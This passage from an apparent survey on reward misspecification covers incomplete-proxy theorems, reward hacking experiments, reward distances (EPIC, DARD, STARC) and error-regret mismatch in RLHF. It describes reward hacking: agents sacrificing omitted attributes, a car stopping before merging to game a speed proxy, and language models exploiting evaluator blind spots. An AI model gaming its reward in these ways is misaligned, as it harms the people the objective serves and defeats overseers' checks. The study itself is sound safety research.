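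The proxy is a continuous, strictly increasing function of only some of the L attributes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call the others "unmentioned". The agent moves continuously from a starting state through possible states. In the long run, its proxy utility approaches the highest achievable value, or grows without limit if there is none. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume nothing else about the agent's path.

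### Why the unmentioned attributes fall

Suppose the agent settles in a state where some unmentioned attribute is above its floor. Because C is strictly increasing in that attribute, lowering it slightly frees some of the limited resource. The agent can spend the freed resource on a mentioned attribute, which raises the proxy utility. The original state was therefore not the best one for the proxy, so the agent would not have settled there. If the agent settles anywhere, every unmentioned attribute must be at its floor.

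This result doesn't yet imply any harm, since the floors might be high enough for the final state to be good. According to the paper's main theorem, harm is certain when, for every number u, the set of states with C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u is compact. Here, compact just means bounded, so pushing any attribute far enough up or down makes the state either impossible or worse than u. The floors are not used in defining this set.

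*This condition holds if and only if, for every u, every incomplete proxy and every unmentioned attribute, optimization eventually brings true utility to u or below, provided that the attribute's floor is low enough.*

If the proxy utility repeatedly comes close to its maximum without converging to it, the theorem guarantees only that true utility keeps returning to about u or lower.

The proof uses the same exchange of resources. A state is acceptable if its true utility is at least u. The set of acceptable states is compact, so one of them has the highest proxy utility. From there, the agent can lower an unmentioned attribute and raise a mentioned one, reaching a possible state with a still higher proxy utility. No state with a proxy utility that high is acceptable. An agent that keeps optimizing must eventually reach that level of proxy utility and stay at or above it, so true utility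 stays below u from then on.

Setting u to the utility of the starting state gives the condition for ending up no better off than at the start, and setting it lower gives the condition for ending up worse off. True utility can never fall below its value when every attribute is at its floor, so a loss can be "without limit" only if the floors are arbitrarily low.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give a condition that is easier to check. They define an attribute's sensitivity as the utility gained per unit of resource spent on it, (∂U/∂sᵢ)/(∂C/∂sᵢ). The sets are compact if three things hold:

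- each attribute's sensitivity never rises as the attribute grows, and tends to zero;
- U and C are both sums of functions of single attributes;
- the resource cost of an extra unit of any attribute never falls below some fixed positive amount.

Either decreasing marginal utility or increasing opportunity cost can be enough for the result to apply, as the next example shows. Skalse and colleagues' description is too narrow because it limits the result to environments with both.

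### An example with two attributes

A delivery firm values speed, a, and the privacy of the people along its routes, b. The two compete, because going round private land takes time, and the limit is a + b ≤ 6. The true utility is

U = 10 − 2^(3 − a) − 2^(3 − b),

so each extra point of speed or privacy is worth half as much as the one before, while its cost stays the same. The proxy is speed alone. The table follows an agent that starts at a = 1 and b = 5 and always uses the whole resource.

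| Speed (the proxy) | Privacy | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5.75 |
| 2 | 4 | 7.50 |
| 3 | 3 | 8.00 |
| 4 | 2 | 7.50 |
| 5 | 1 | 5.75 |
| 6 | 0 | 1.88 |
| 7 | −1 | −6.06 |
| 8 | −2 | −22.03 |

True utility rises at first because the firm began with too little speed. By the last step, an extra point of speed is worth about 0.03, and the privacy given up for it is worth 16. With a privacy floor of 2, the agent stops at a true utility of 7.5, which is higher than at the start. With a floor of 1, true utility ends where it began, and with any lower floor it ends lower.

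Suppose speed and privacy don't compete, and have separate limits of 6 and 5. Lowering privacy then frees no resources for speed, so the exchange in the proof fails. If the agent leaves privacy alone, it reaches a utility of about 9.63. But the proxy gives the agent no reason to protect privacy, so the agent may still damage it by accident.

The theorem also no longer guarantees harm if trading privacy for speed always stays worthwhile. For example, if the limit is still a + b ≤ 6 but U = 2a + b, then U equals 6 + a along the limit, so an agent that maximizes speed raises true utility without bound. The set of acceptable states is unbounded, and no acceptable state has the highest proxy utility. But a proxy for privacy alone would lower true utility without bound, because U also equals 12 − b along the limit. When compactness fails, some incomplete proxies may be safe, but others may still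 do unlimited harm.

The paper's example is a content recommendation system. Its designers value ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and their true utility U is the sum of the four. The squares of the attributes can add up to at most 100. If the proxy is the sum of revenue and engagement, the optimum puts about 7.07 into each and nothing into the others, for a true utility of about 14.1, whereas an equal split would give 20. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell present this as a case of their theorem, but strictly it isn't one. Pushing an attribute below zero increases its square, which uses up resources instead of freeing them, so true utility falls no lower than about 14.1. Losses are also limited in a Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions, where returns have a lowest possible value.

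One NeurIPS reviewer argued that the main theorem depends largely on the strict-increase assumptions, and paraphrased it as close to a tautology: moving arbitrarily far must lower utility arbitrarily unless one can move arbitrarily far without doing so. Another doubted that a fixed list of numbers could represent human preferences over broad tasks. The first criticism is fair as a description of the proof, but the theorem still shows that a designer has to check whether the omitted attributes compete with the rewarded ones and how low they can go.

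### Limiting impact and updating the proxy

One remedy in the paper is to make the agent keep every unmentioned attribute at its starting value. The designer then uses the true utility with those attributes fixed as the proxy, so any gain in the proxy is an equal gain in true utility. If the delivery agent started with a speed of 1 and a privacy of 3, it could use the two spare units of resource to raise its speed to 3, which would raise true utility from 5 to 8. With a starting privacy of 5 instead, it would have no spare units and could not raise its speed.

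The designer doesn't have to list the unmentioned attributes for this to work, but the agent must somehow hold them all constant. The designer also has to know how the mentioned attributes trade off against one another. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell concede that limiting the impact on a large and unknown set of attributes is hard. A NeurIPS reviewer added that limiting it may be undesirable. For example, if a tree's height is not in the proxy, the agent would have to keep cutting the tree back as it grows. The remedy therefore suits only a world where nothing changes unless the agent changes it.

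The other remedy lets the designer inspect the state at regular intervals and then keep the proxy, replace it or switch the agent off. This doesn't help in the worst case, because before the first inspection an agent could destroy a huge amount of some attribute the proxy omits in exchange for a tiny gain in the proxy. The paper therefore assumes an efficient agent, which lowers the omitted attributes only as much as it must to achieve its gains in the included ones.

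If the proxy covers the attributes with the highest sensitivities, any improvement in the proxy that an efficient agent makes close to the current state also raises true utility, because the agent moves resources from attributes where they add less utility to attributes where they add more. In the delivery example, speed is at first 16 times as sensitive as privacy, so speed is the right proxy. At a = b = 3 the sensitivities are equal, and the designer should stop the agent. The inspections must also be frequent enough, because an agent that raises speed from 1 to 7 between two inspections lowers true utility from 5.75 to −6.06.

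This remedy requires the designer to know the sensitivities in each new state, which depend on both U and C. The agent must also change the world slowly and leave the designer free to change the proxy. The reviewer who raised the growing tree example objected that a designer who knew U could use it as the reward. The objection is weaker if the proxy covers only one attribute, since the designer needs to know only which attribute currently has the highest sensitivity. But designers often omit an attribute because they haven't thought of it, and then they can't compare its sensitivity with the others'.

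Combining the remedies gives the strongest result. If the proxy always covers the most and least sensitive attributes and the agent holds all the others constant, repeated updates lead to the best possible state. The combination requires everything that each remedy requires.

### Experiments with faulty rewards

In 2022, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt tested what happens when agents of different abilities optimize faulty rewards. They distinguished three kinds of misspecification:

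- **Wrong weights:** the proxy covers the same goals as the true reward but gives them the wrong relative importance, as proxy B does with its penalty of 3.
- **Wrong concept:** the proxy measures a different quantity that is meant to capture the same idea, such as average speed instead of journey time.
- **Wrong scope:** the proxy measures the right quantity over too small an area or too short a period.

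Their nine proxies, five of which led to reward hacking, were for simulated tasks such as controlling traffic and managing blood glucose. They varied the agents' capabilities in four ways: model size, training time, the precision of the available actions and the noise in the observations. More capable agents often earned a higher proxy reward but a lower true reward than less capable ones.

The decline was sometimes abrupt. In one traffic task, an agent controlled a car joining a busy highway. The proxy rewarded high average speed, while the true reward favoured short journeys. Smaller models merged into the traffic, but larger ones stopped the car before it merged. This kept the more numerous cars on the highway moving fast but left the agent's car stuck. Tests on the smaller models would have given little warning of this behaviour. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt therefore proposed detecting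 anomalous policies as a research task and supplied some simple detectors.

### Later results on omission and wrong weights

Adding every missing attribute to the proxy does not remove the problem. *Against Proxy Optimization* (Neth, 2026) discusses when maximizing a proxy is harmful and suggests that the answer poses problems for applying decision theory. According to *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026), Neth criticizes the 2020 model for considering only proxies that omit attributes. A proxy can also respond to every attribute but be simpler than the true utility.

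Cross and colleagues analyse proxies that increase with every attribute but may trade them off wrongly, assuming that the set of possible attribute values is bounded. The Pareto frontier is the set of states in which no attribute can rise without another falling. Under unlimited optimization, some proxy of this kind is certain to drive true utility to a level η or below if and only if at least one state on the frontier has a true utility of η or less.

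In the delivery example, let both attributes have a floor of zero. The proxy 2a + b includes privacy, but its maximum is at a = 6 and b = 0, just as if the designer had left privacy out. True utility there is 1.88, the lowest value on the frontier, so no proxy that increases with both attributes can lead to anything worse in the limit. The worst possible state, with both attributes at zero, has a utility of −6, so including both attributes does give some protection. The theorem shows only that harmful proxies exist, and Cross and colleagues say it doesn't establish how likely training is to produce one.

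Even a small error in weight can do a lot of harm when an agent acts over a long period. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a task in which the terminal goal, the thing the designer wants, earns a reward of M. The proxy is correct except at an instrumental goal, a state valuable mainly as a step towards the terminal goal. There it gives M/20. After reaching the terminal goal, the agent has to spend a very long time in an ordinary state. If M is large enough, the agent gets a higher average proxy reward by staying at the instrumental goal for ever.

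Omission has milder effects in other work. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, model an agent that divides a fixed amount of effort among several dimensions of quality, only some of which its evaluators measure. The agent still gives some weight to the true objective, so it neglects the unmeasured dimensions but does not necessarily abandon them. The model builds on a 1991 result in economics by Holmström and Milgrom, who showed that workers shift effort towards tasks that are easy to measure.

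For example, suppose quality in each of two equally important dimensions is the square root of the effort spent on it, and the total effort available is 10. The best split is 5 and 5, for a total quality of 4.47. If the agent gives the unmeasured dimension half the weight of the measured one, it splits its effort 8 and 2, and total quality falls only to 4.24. Ignoring the unmeasured dimension causes no loss if the best plan already puts no effort into it, so Wang and Huang's claim that some loss is inevitable isn't always true.

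They also argue that the problem grows as agents get more tools, because each pair of interacting tools adds a dimension of quality. If spending on evaluation grows more slowly than the square of the number of tools, the fraction of dimensions measured tends to zero. But this fraction counts all dimensions equally, so it doesn't by itself determine how much true utility is lost.

In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) describe omission in rewards for large language models as compression. An evaluator reduces many qualities to one score, so a valid proof and a fabricated argument can score the same. They propose that strong optimization drives models towards such blind spots, where high scores are easier to obtain. They present this as a hypothesis that organizes the experimental evidence and do not give a bound on the loss.

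## Distances between rewards and the regret they bound

Leaving out an attribute or weighting it wrongly changes the numbers in a reward. If the change is small at every step, it can do only limited damage, and the proof is short. Suppose the proxy and the true reward differ by at most e for every action in every state. The two returns of any policy then differ by at most e + γe + γ²e + …, which is e/(1 − γ). Let π₁ be any policy and let π₂ be a policy with at least as high a proxy return. Then

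J0(π₁) ≤ J1(π₁) + e/(1 − γ)

J1(π₁) + e/(1 − γ) ≤ J1(π₂) + e/(1 − γ)

J1(π₂) + e/(1 − γ) ≤ J0(π₂) + 2e/(1 − γ).

Moving from π₁ to π₂ therefore lowers the true return by at most 2e/(1 − γ). When π₁ is the best policy under the true reward and π₂ the best under the proxy, this bounds the regret. In *STARC*, Skalse and colleagues prove the inequality as a pair of lemmas, which they use to prove their upper bound.

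If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the highest possible return is 1/(1 − γ), so optimizing a reward that is off by at most 0.01 per step loses at most 2 per cent of that maximum, whatever the discount factor γ. Unlike errors in a model of the environment, errors in the reward don't change which states the agent expects to reach, so they add up over time without compounding.

In the delivery example, with the factor 1/(1 − γ) removed, the bound is 2e. Proxy A's value for the yard is off by 5 and its other two values are correct, so the bound is 10, while the actual regret is 4. Subtracting 2.5 from every entry of proxy A doesn't change how it ranks the options, but every entry is then off by 2.5, which halves the bound to 5. So the bound depends partly on an arbitrary choice about how to write the reward.

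### Why the raw difference misleads

The most obvious problem is scale. Doubling the true reward changes the entry for abandoning the parcel by 10 but does not change how the reward ranks policies. If the true reward is instead divided by 1,000, no entry differs from its own negative by more than 0.02. Yet the scaled reward and its negative rank all policies in opposite orders, and an agent trained on the negative abandons every parcel. The elementary bound still holds because the regret is only 0.014, but that is the entire gap between the best and worst policies' returns. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) use the same two observations to reject Euclidean distance between rewards as a measure of how safe it is to optimize one in place of the other.

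Potential shaping is less obvious. It applies to rewards R(s, a, s′) that may also depend on the next state s′. It adds the trivial reward mentioned earlier, in which Φ gives each state a number, its potential:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Designers use such terms as hints that reward the agent for progress towards a goal, so that it learns faster than it would from a single reward at the end. Because the hints are trivial, they leave the policy ordering unchanged. In the earlier corridor, where two steps right lead to a door worth 1, suppose the midpoint has a potential of 10. The hint then adds 10 to the reward for the first step right and subtracts 10 from the reward for any step away from the midpoint. These changes to individual rewards leave every return the same. Reaching the door still earns 10 + 1 − 10 = 1 in total, and turning back at the midpoint still earns 0.

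Gleave and colleagues note that adding a constant c to every reward is a special case of potential shaping, with a potential of c/(γ − 1) in every state. They also cite a 1999 result by Ng, Harada and Russell: for any added term that is not potential shaping, there is some reward and some transition function for which none of the original optimal policies remain optimal.

In an environment with known transitions, one more change to the reward is harmless. A policy's return depends only on the average reward over possible next states, so an action that always gives a reward of 4 is worth as much as one that gives 8 if a fair coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. Skalse and Abate (2024) call a change that preserves this average S′-redistribution. Their paper, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, shows that two rewards have the same policy ordering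 if and only if some combination of potential shaping, S′-redistribution and multiplication by a positive number turns one into the other. A useful distance should therefore be zero when two rewards differ only by these changes and positive otherwise.

### EPIC

Gleave and colleagues took the first step with the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, or EPIC, which compares two rewards without training a policy on either. It first removes shaping by replacing each reward R with

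C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[ γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′) ].

The capital letters stand for states and actions drawn independently from distributions that the user chooses. Raising the potential of s by 1 subtracts 1 from both the reward for leaving s and the average reward for leaving s. The formula subtracts that average, so the change cancels. The term for s′ works the same way, and the last term removes any constant.

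The second step measures the correlation ρ between the two converted rewards over a coverage distribution, which is a chosen distribution of transitions. The EPIC distance is √((1 − ρ)/2). It runs from 0 for perfectly correlated rewards to 1 for exactly opposed ones, and multiplying either reward by a positive constant does not change it. The delivery example has only one state, so the first step subtracts each reward's mean. If all three options are equally likely in the coverage distribution, proxy A has a correlation of 0.94 with the true reward and an EPIC distance of 0.17.

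EPIC also obeys the triangle inequality, so the distance between two rewards is at most the sum of their distances to a third. Unhackability gives no similar guarantee because it is not transitive. Gleave and colleagues suggest using the inequality for benchmarks, by building a stand-in that is close to the true reward but takes fewer resources to evaluate, then comparing many learned rewards with it.

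Their regret bound concerns optimal policies. Let π* be optimal under the true reward and π̂ under the proxy. Suppose that, at every time step, neither policy makes any transition more than K times as often as the coverage distribution does. Then

J0(π*) − J0(π̂) ≤ 16 K ‖R0‖₂ D / (1 − γ),

where D is the EPIC distance and ‖R0‖₂ is the size of the true reward. The conversion uses no information about the real transitions, so one measurement gives a bound in every environment with the same states, actions and discount factor, with a K that depends on the environment. The bound tends to zero as the distance does, but it is loose. For proxy A, K is 3 and the Euclidean length of the true reward is about 10.8. With the factor 1/(1 − γ) removed, the bound comes to about 88, while the returns span only 14.

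### DARD

EPIC's independence from the environment has a cost. Because it draws states independently, it asks for the reward of transitions that can't happen, such as a household robot jumping across a room in one step. A reward written by hand may have a sensible value there, but a neural network trained on real transitions has never seen anything like it. In *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022) replace the independent draws with draws from a model of the environment:

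C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[ γR(s′, A, S″) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S′, A, S″) ].

Here S′ is a state that the model predicts from s, and S″ is one that it predicts from s′. Shaping cancels as before, and the last step again computes a correlation. The result is the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD).

Wulfe and colleagues tested EPIC and DARD in two simulations. In the first, an agent had to reach a goal among bouncing balls. They trained a network to reproduce a shaped version of the true reward. Agents trained on the network's output earned 12.0 per episode under the true reward, more than the 9.6 earned by agents trained on the true reward itself, without the shaping hints. But EPIC put the network at a distance of 0.69 from the true reward, about the distance between two uncorrelated rewards, while DARD put it at 0.03.

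The other simulation was Reacher, in which a robot arm moves its tip to a target. One network, trained directly on reward values, led to an episode return of 82.3. A second, trained on comparisons between pairs of runs, led to 32.8. EPIC ranked the second as closer to the true reward, at 0.165 against 0.182, while DARD correctly ranked the first as closer, at 0.050 against 0.064. The DARD distances are close together even though one policy's return was less than half the other's, so DARD is better evidence about ranking than about the size of the difference in return.

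Wulfe and colleagues give no regret bound for DARD, which requires a transition model that stays accurate in deployment. They also found it unsuitable where nearby transitions all have similar rewards, as in robotics with very short time steps, because subtracting the neighbours' rewards then leaves mostly noise.

Skalse and colleagues also object that DARD's last term involves a jump from a successor of s to a successor of s′, which may be impossible. In their example, the agent cycles through three states in a fixed order whatever it does, and every possible move has zero reward. Two rewards that differ only on the impossible moves can then have a positive DARD distance, even though all policies do equally well under both.

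### STARC

STARC, short for Standardised Reward Comparison, is a family of distances that ignore all three harmless changes. Computing one takes three steps.

1. **Canonicalize.** Apply a linear function c that changes a reward only by shaping and S′-redistribution, and that gives two rewards the same result exactly when they differ only in those ways.
2. **Normalize.** Divide the result by its size under some norm n (a measure of a vector's length). A trivial reward becomes zero at the first step and stays there.
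3. **Measure.** Take the distance between the two normalized rewards, using any norm or a measure that stays within constant factors of one.

One choice for the first step is value-adjusted levelling, or VAL. It uses any fixed policy, such as choosing actions uniformly at random, with V(s) as that policy's expected discounted reward from state s onwards. VAL replaces R(s, a, s′) with the average of R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′) over the next states S′ that can follow. The values V act as a potential, and the averaging removes S′-redistribution. An algorithm can estimate VAL by sampling, without a table of transition probabilities.

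Another choice is to project each reward onto the directions that lie along the polytope of visit counts. This removes the perpendicular part, which adds the same amount to every policy's return. How differently two non-trivial rewards order policies then depends only on the angle between their projections. Every STARC distance agrees with this angle up to constant factors. The angle can also be used to decide when to stop optimizing a proxy.

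For the delivery agent, projection subtracts a reward vector's mean from each of its entries. The true reward (−10, 4, 0) becomes (−8, 6, 2), and proxy A's (−10, 4, 5) becomes (−29/3, 13/3, 16/3). Their dot product is 114 and their lengths are about 10.20 and 11.86, so the angle between them has a cosine of 0.943 and is about 19.5 degrees. Scaled to length 1, the two vectors are about 0.34 apart.

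Skalse and Abate halve this distance so that it runs from 0, where two rewards order policies the same way, to 1, where they order them in opposite ways. In this one-state example, the halved distance for proxy A is 0.17, the same as its EPIC and DARD distances. Skalse and Abate put orthogonal rewards at about 0.5, but their formula gives √2/2, or about 0.71. The distance is 0.5 when one reward is trivial and the other is not.

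The table compares four penalties for crossing the yard. The true penalty is 5. Losses are fractions of the range of true returns, which is 14. The last column shows the largest loss from switching to a policy that the proxy ranks at least as high as the original.

| Penalty in the proxy | Angle | Distance (not halved) | Regret of proxy's best policy | Worst loss for any pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
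| 0 (proxy A) | 19.5° | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 16.1° | 0.28 | 0 or 0.29, depending on the tie | 0.29 |
| 3 (proxy B) | 8.5° | 0.15 | 0 | 0.14 |
| 10 | 23.3° | 0.40 | 0 | 0.36 |

Proxy A's worst pair consists of the lawful route and a policy that cuts across the yard 14 times in 15 and otherwise abandons the parcel, not the two optimal policies. Moving from the first to the second keeps the proxy return at 4 but lowers the true return from 4 to −0.67. The distance follows the last column closely. It is a much weaker guide to the regret of the optimum, which drops from 0.29 to 0 as the penalty passes 1, while the distance barely changes. A proxy with a penalty of 10 is even farther from the true reward than proxy A is, though it leads a fully optimizing agent to the right choice.

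### The upper and lower bounds

Skalse and colleagues prove two theorems about any STARC distance d in a fixed environment with finitely many states and actions, where every state is reachable. Here range(J0) is the difference between the highest and lowest true returns.

*Upper bound: there is a positive constant U such that, for all rewards R0 and R1 and all policies π₁ and π₂ with J1(π₂) ≥ J1(π₁),*

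J0(π₁) − J0(π₂) ≤ U · range(J0) · d(R0, R1).

*Lower bound: there is a positive constant L such that, for all rewards R0 and R1, some policies π₁ and π₂ satisfy J1(π₂) ≥ J1(π₁) and*

J0(π₁) − J0(π₂) ≥ L · range(J0) · d(R0, R1).

The constants may depend on the environment and on the distance chosen, but not on the rewards or policies. A small distance therefore ensures that any policy change that doesn't lower the proxy reward loses little true reward. A small distance is also necessary for this guarantee, because when the distance is large, at least one such change loses a lot of true reward. Training may never make that change, so the lower bound doesn't imply that any particular training run will cause harm.

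The upper bound follows from applying the three-line argument at the start to the normalized rewards. Canonicalizing and normalizing preserve both policy orderings, so a small difference between the normalized rewards limits the loss under the normalized true reward. Scaling back up gives the loss under the original true reward. We can then replace the norm n with the range of returns, because the range is also a norm on canonicalized rewards and any two norms on a finite-dimensional space agree up to constant factors.

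The lower bound uses the fact that the polytope of visit counts has volume within its own flat space, so it contains a ball of some diameter b. Suppose the angle θ between the projected rewards is at most 90 degrees. Among the lines through the ball's centre along which the proxy return is constant, there is one along which the true return changes fastest. The policies at the two points where this line meets the ball's surface have the same proxy return, but their true returns differ by b sin θ times the length of the projected true reward. At angles above 90 degrees, the ball contains a pair of policies with a loss at least as great as at 90 degrees.

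Together, the theorems imply that any distance with both an upper and a lower bound of this kind is equivalent to every STARC distance up to constant factors. Let W be the worst loss for a given pair of rewards, as a fraction of the range. If d and d′ are two such distances, then L·d ≤ W ≤ U′·d′, so d is at most U′/L times d′, and the same holds with the roles exchanged. Skalse and colleagues conclude that one should not expect to improve substantially on STARC. This is right about which rewards count as arbitrarily close, but the constant factors can be large enough to matter in practice.

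### Why EPIC's bound does not carry over

EPIC has an upper bound on regret, which Skalse and colleagues extend from optimal policies to all pairs of policies. But the bound scales with the magnitude of the reward, ‖R0‖₂, which can be very large in a given environment even when the returns hardly vary.

For example, suppose each of the delivery agent's choices is followed by a fair coin flip, whose result becomes the next state. Take the true reward and its negative, and add to both a term that is 1,000 on heads and −1,000 on tails. The term averages to zero, so the two rewards still rank all policies in opposite orders, and the regret is 100 per cent of the range. But the shared term dominates the correlation. With states and actions drawn uniformly, the EPIC distance is only about 0.006, and making the term larger brings it arbitrarily close to zero. EPIC's bound still holds because ‖R0‖₂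 grows with the term, but no fixed constant can make a bound relative to the range hold. A STARC distance averages over the coin first, which removes the term and leaves two opposite rewards.

EPIC doesn't give a lower bound on regret either. Skalse and colleagues construct two reward functions that are identical except that, for one action, the rewards for two next states are swapped. These reward functions order policies identically under every transition function, but the EPIC distance between them is positive.

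The comparison is slightly unfair to EPIC, which is meant to hold across environments. If the agent's choices could bias the coin, the 1,000 would matter more than anything else in the reward, and a distance that had discarded it would mislead. Gleave and colleagues point out that no distance can bound regret from below in all environments at once. If the next state is random whatever the agent does, and the reward depends only on states, all policies have the same expected return and no error in the reward causes regret. A STARC distance can bound regret from both sides because it is computed for one set of transitions, so it has to be recomputed if the environment changes.

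### What the constants mean in practice

The theorems establish that U and L exist but do not give their values. In the delivery example, both can be calculated because the polytope is an equilateral triangle. For the distance between unit vectors, the smallest valid U is 2/√3, or about 1.15, and the largest valid L is 1/2. Proxy A's distance of 0.34 therefore guarantees that no change that raises the proxy reward lowers the true reward by more than 39 per cent of its range, and the actual worst case is 33 per cent.

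In other environments, a small distance can allow much more regret than in the delivery triangle. Suppose each round is an ordinary delivery with probability 0.999 and an emergency with probability 0.001, regardless of what the agent did before, and each round has a right action and a wrong one. The right action is worth 1 more than the wrong one in an ordinary round and 999 more in an emergency, so the two kinds of round contribute equally to the average return. If a proxy values emergencies correctly but swaps the rewards of the two ordinary actions, optimizing it loses half the range of possible average returns. Yet the proxy's Euclidean distance from the true reward, after canonicalizing and normalizing, is only 0.002, so U must be at least about 250 in this environment.

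Another distance in the STARC family has an explicit constant. It normalizes by the range of returns instead of the Euclidean length, and measures the largest difference at any single step. The elementary bound then applies directly, with U = 2/(1 − γ), or 2 when the returns are multiplied by 1 − γ. For proxy A this distance is 0.21, so regret is at most 43 per cent of the range, a slightly weaker guarantee than before. For the emergency example it is 0.5, which guarantees nothing but gives no false reassurance. However, finding the range requires finding the best and worst policies under each reward, which is the computation that reward distances were meant to avoid.

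In a small environment with known transitions, one can compute the worst loss for any pair of rewards directly, without a distance, by solving a linear program in two sets of visit counts. This works because both the returns and the balance conditions are linear. Distances are useful in larger environments, where no one can solve that program, and in theory, where a formula is easier to work with than an optimization. Both approaches require the true reward or a trusted substitute, which a team can arrange for a benchmark. Outside benchmarks, Gleave and colleagues propose comparing rewards learned by different methods and giving more credence to large clusters, though methods with a shared flaw could also form a cluster. Estimating how far a learned reward lies from an unknown true one is a separate problem of learning from data.

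### How well the distances track regret

Skalse and colleagues tested whether the choice of distance matters in typical cases by comparing 49,152 pairs of rewards in random environments with 32 states, 4 actions and a discount factor of 0.95. Two rewards drawn independently are almost always nearly at right angles, so the researchers also moved from one reward to the other in 16 small steps to get closer pairs. For each pair, they computed the regret of optimizing one reward when the other is true, as a fraction of the range, and averaged the two directions. They then correlated regret with 222 distances, built by combining different methods of canonicalizing, normalizing and measuring.

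| Method of canonicalizing | Correlation with regret, Euclidean norms | Correlation with regret, best norms tried |
|---|---|---|
| EPIC | 0.778 | 0.830 |
| DARD | 0.782 | 0.861 |
| STARC (VAL) | 0.856 | 0.873 |

STARC clearly outperforms EPIC and DARD when all three use the Euclidean norms of the original EPIC and DARD. When each uses the norms that suit it best, STARC's correlation is only 0.012 higher than DARD's. The highest correlation, 0.876, came from a variant that removes shaping but not S′-redistribution, and so isn't a STARC distance. Among the normalized distances based on VAL, which the theory treats as equivalent up to constants, correlations ranged from 0.707 to 0.873. The choice of norm can therefore matter more than the choice between EPIC and STARC.

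The design of the test also favours STARC. The random rewards vary with the next state. VAL averages that variation away, while EPIC keeps it because it could matter in other environments, which the test didn't include. The test also measured the regret of optimal policies only, so it doesn't check the theorems about all pairs. It does support using STARC to rank proxies in an environment with fixed transitions.

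The second experiment used the Reacher arm, whose states and actions are continuous, so Skalse and colleagues had to estimate the distance by sampling. They compared the true reward with four others, using VAL and Euclidean norms. They did not halve the distance, so exact values lie between 0 and 2.

| Compared reward | Estimated distance | Exact or expected distance |
|---|---|---|
| True reward with random shaping | 0.90 | 0 |
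| True reward plus a second, less important target | 1.26 | small |
| Random reward | 1.38 | about 1.41 |
| Negative of the true reward | 1.71 | 2 |

The estimates put the four rewards in the right order, but an equivalent reward, which should be at a distance of 0, came out at about 0.9. Skalse and colleagues suggest this is because the estimate sums absolute values, so all noise counts as positive. That would explain why the first estimate is too high, but not why the last is too low. Independent noise in the two canonicalized rewards would explain both errors, because it weakens any correlation between them, positive or negative, and pulls every estimate towards 1.41. Such estimates can still rank proxies, but using one in the upper bound is unsafe even when U is known. For a badly wrong proxy, the estimate can fall below the true distance, and the result would then no longer bound the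 regret.

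## Learned rewards with small test error and large regret

A team that learns a reward from human judgements usually cannot measure that reward's distance from the true one. It can measure the test error, which is the average error on examples kept out of training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way to train language models, people compare pairs of outputs and a network called a reward model learns to predict their choices. Training then optimizes the language model for the reward model's score. The survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) examines what a good fit to the preference data guarantees once the language model is optimized for that score. The elementary bound in the last section depends on the largest error at any step, which can be large even when the average error is small.

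In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) define an error-regret mismatch as a case where a learned reward has low error on the data distribution but optimizing it produces a policy with large regret. The mismatch arises mainly from distributional shift, because optimization changes how often the agent takes each action. They prove that a sufficiently low expected test error guarantees low worst-case regret, but that for any fixed expected test error, some realistic data distributions allow a mismatch.

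### One misjudged action

Suppose the delivery company learns a reward from past deliveries. In 89.9 per cent of them the agent took the lawful route, in 10 per cent it abandoned the parcel, and in 0.1 per cent it cut across the yard. The learned reward is right about the first two options but assigns 5 instead of 0 to crossing the yard, so it is the same as proxy A. Its average absolute error is only 0.001 × 5 = 0.005, but fully optimizing it still leads to a regret of 4. A test on 1,000 randomly chosen deliveries has a 37 per cent chance of including no yard crossings, in which case the measured error would be zero.

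A general bound follows from the same arithmetic. Let D(s, a) be the share of the data in which the agent takes action a in state s, and let R̂ be the learned reward. The expected error is

ε = Σ D(s, a) |R̂(s, a) − R0(s, a)|.

Multiply returns and visit counts by 1 − γ, so that each policy's visit counts sum to 1. If moving from π₁ to π₂ does not lower the learned return, any fall in true return must come from the difference between the two rewards, weighted by the change in visit counts:

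J0(π₁) − J0(π₂) ≤ Σ |F₁(s, a) − F₂(s, a)| |R̂(s, a) − R0(s, a)| ≤ ε / D_min,

where D_min is the smallest share of any state and action in the data. The last step holds because no visit count changes by more than 1. To guarantee a regret of at most L, it is therefore enough to have ε ≤ L · D_min. In the example the bound is 0.005/0.001 = 5, close to the actual regret of 4.

The allowed average error shrinks in proportion to the rarest action's share of the data. For the yard to look as good as the lawful route, the errors on the two options must add up to at least 4, and they raise the average error least when they all fall on the rarer option. The table keeps abandonment at 10 per cent of the data.

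| Yard's share of the data | Average error of proxy A | Average error below which the agent is sure to choose the lawful route |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 1% | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| 0.1% | 0.005 | 0.004 |
| 0.01% | 0.0005 | 0.0004 |

Proxy A has a regret of 4 in every row. The table also suggests why the two theorems of Fluri and colleagues are compatible. For a fixed distribution that covers every action, a small enough error guarantees low regret. But for any acceptable error chosen in advance, there is a distribution in which a bad action is so rare that a learned reward can grossly misjudge it and stay within the limit.

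For language models, D_min is useless in practice. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or parts of words), there are about 10⁴⁷ possible sequences of ten tokens, so the rarest has a share of at most 10⁻⁴⁷. A usable bound has to depend on the outputs that the trained policy is most likely to produce.

### How optimization amplifies the error

Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, give such a bound. For any policy π with visit counts F, the gap between its learned return Ĵ(π) and its true return satisfies

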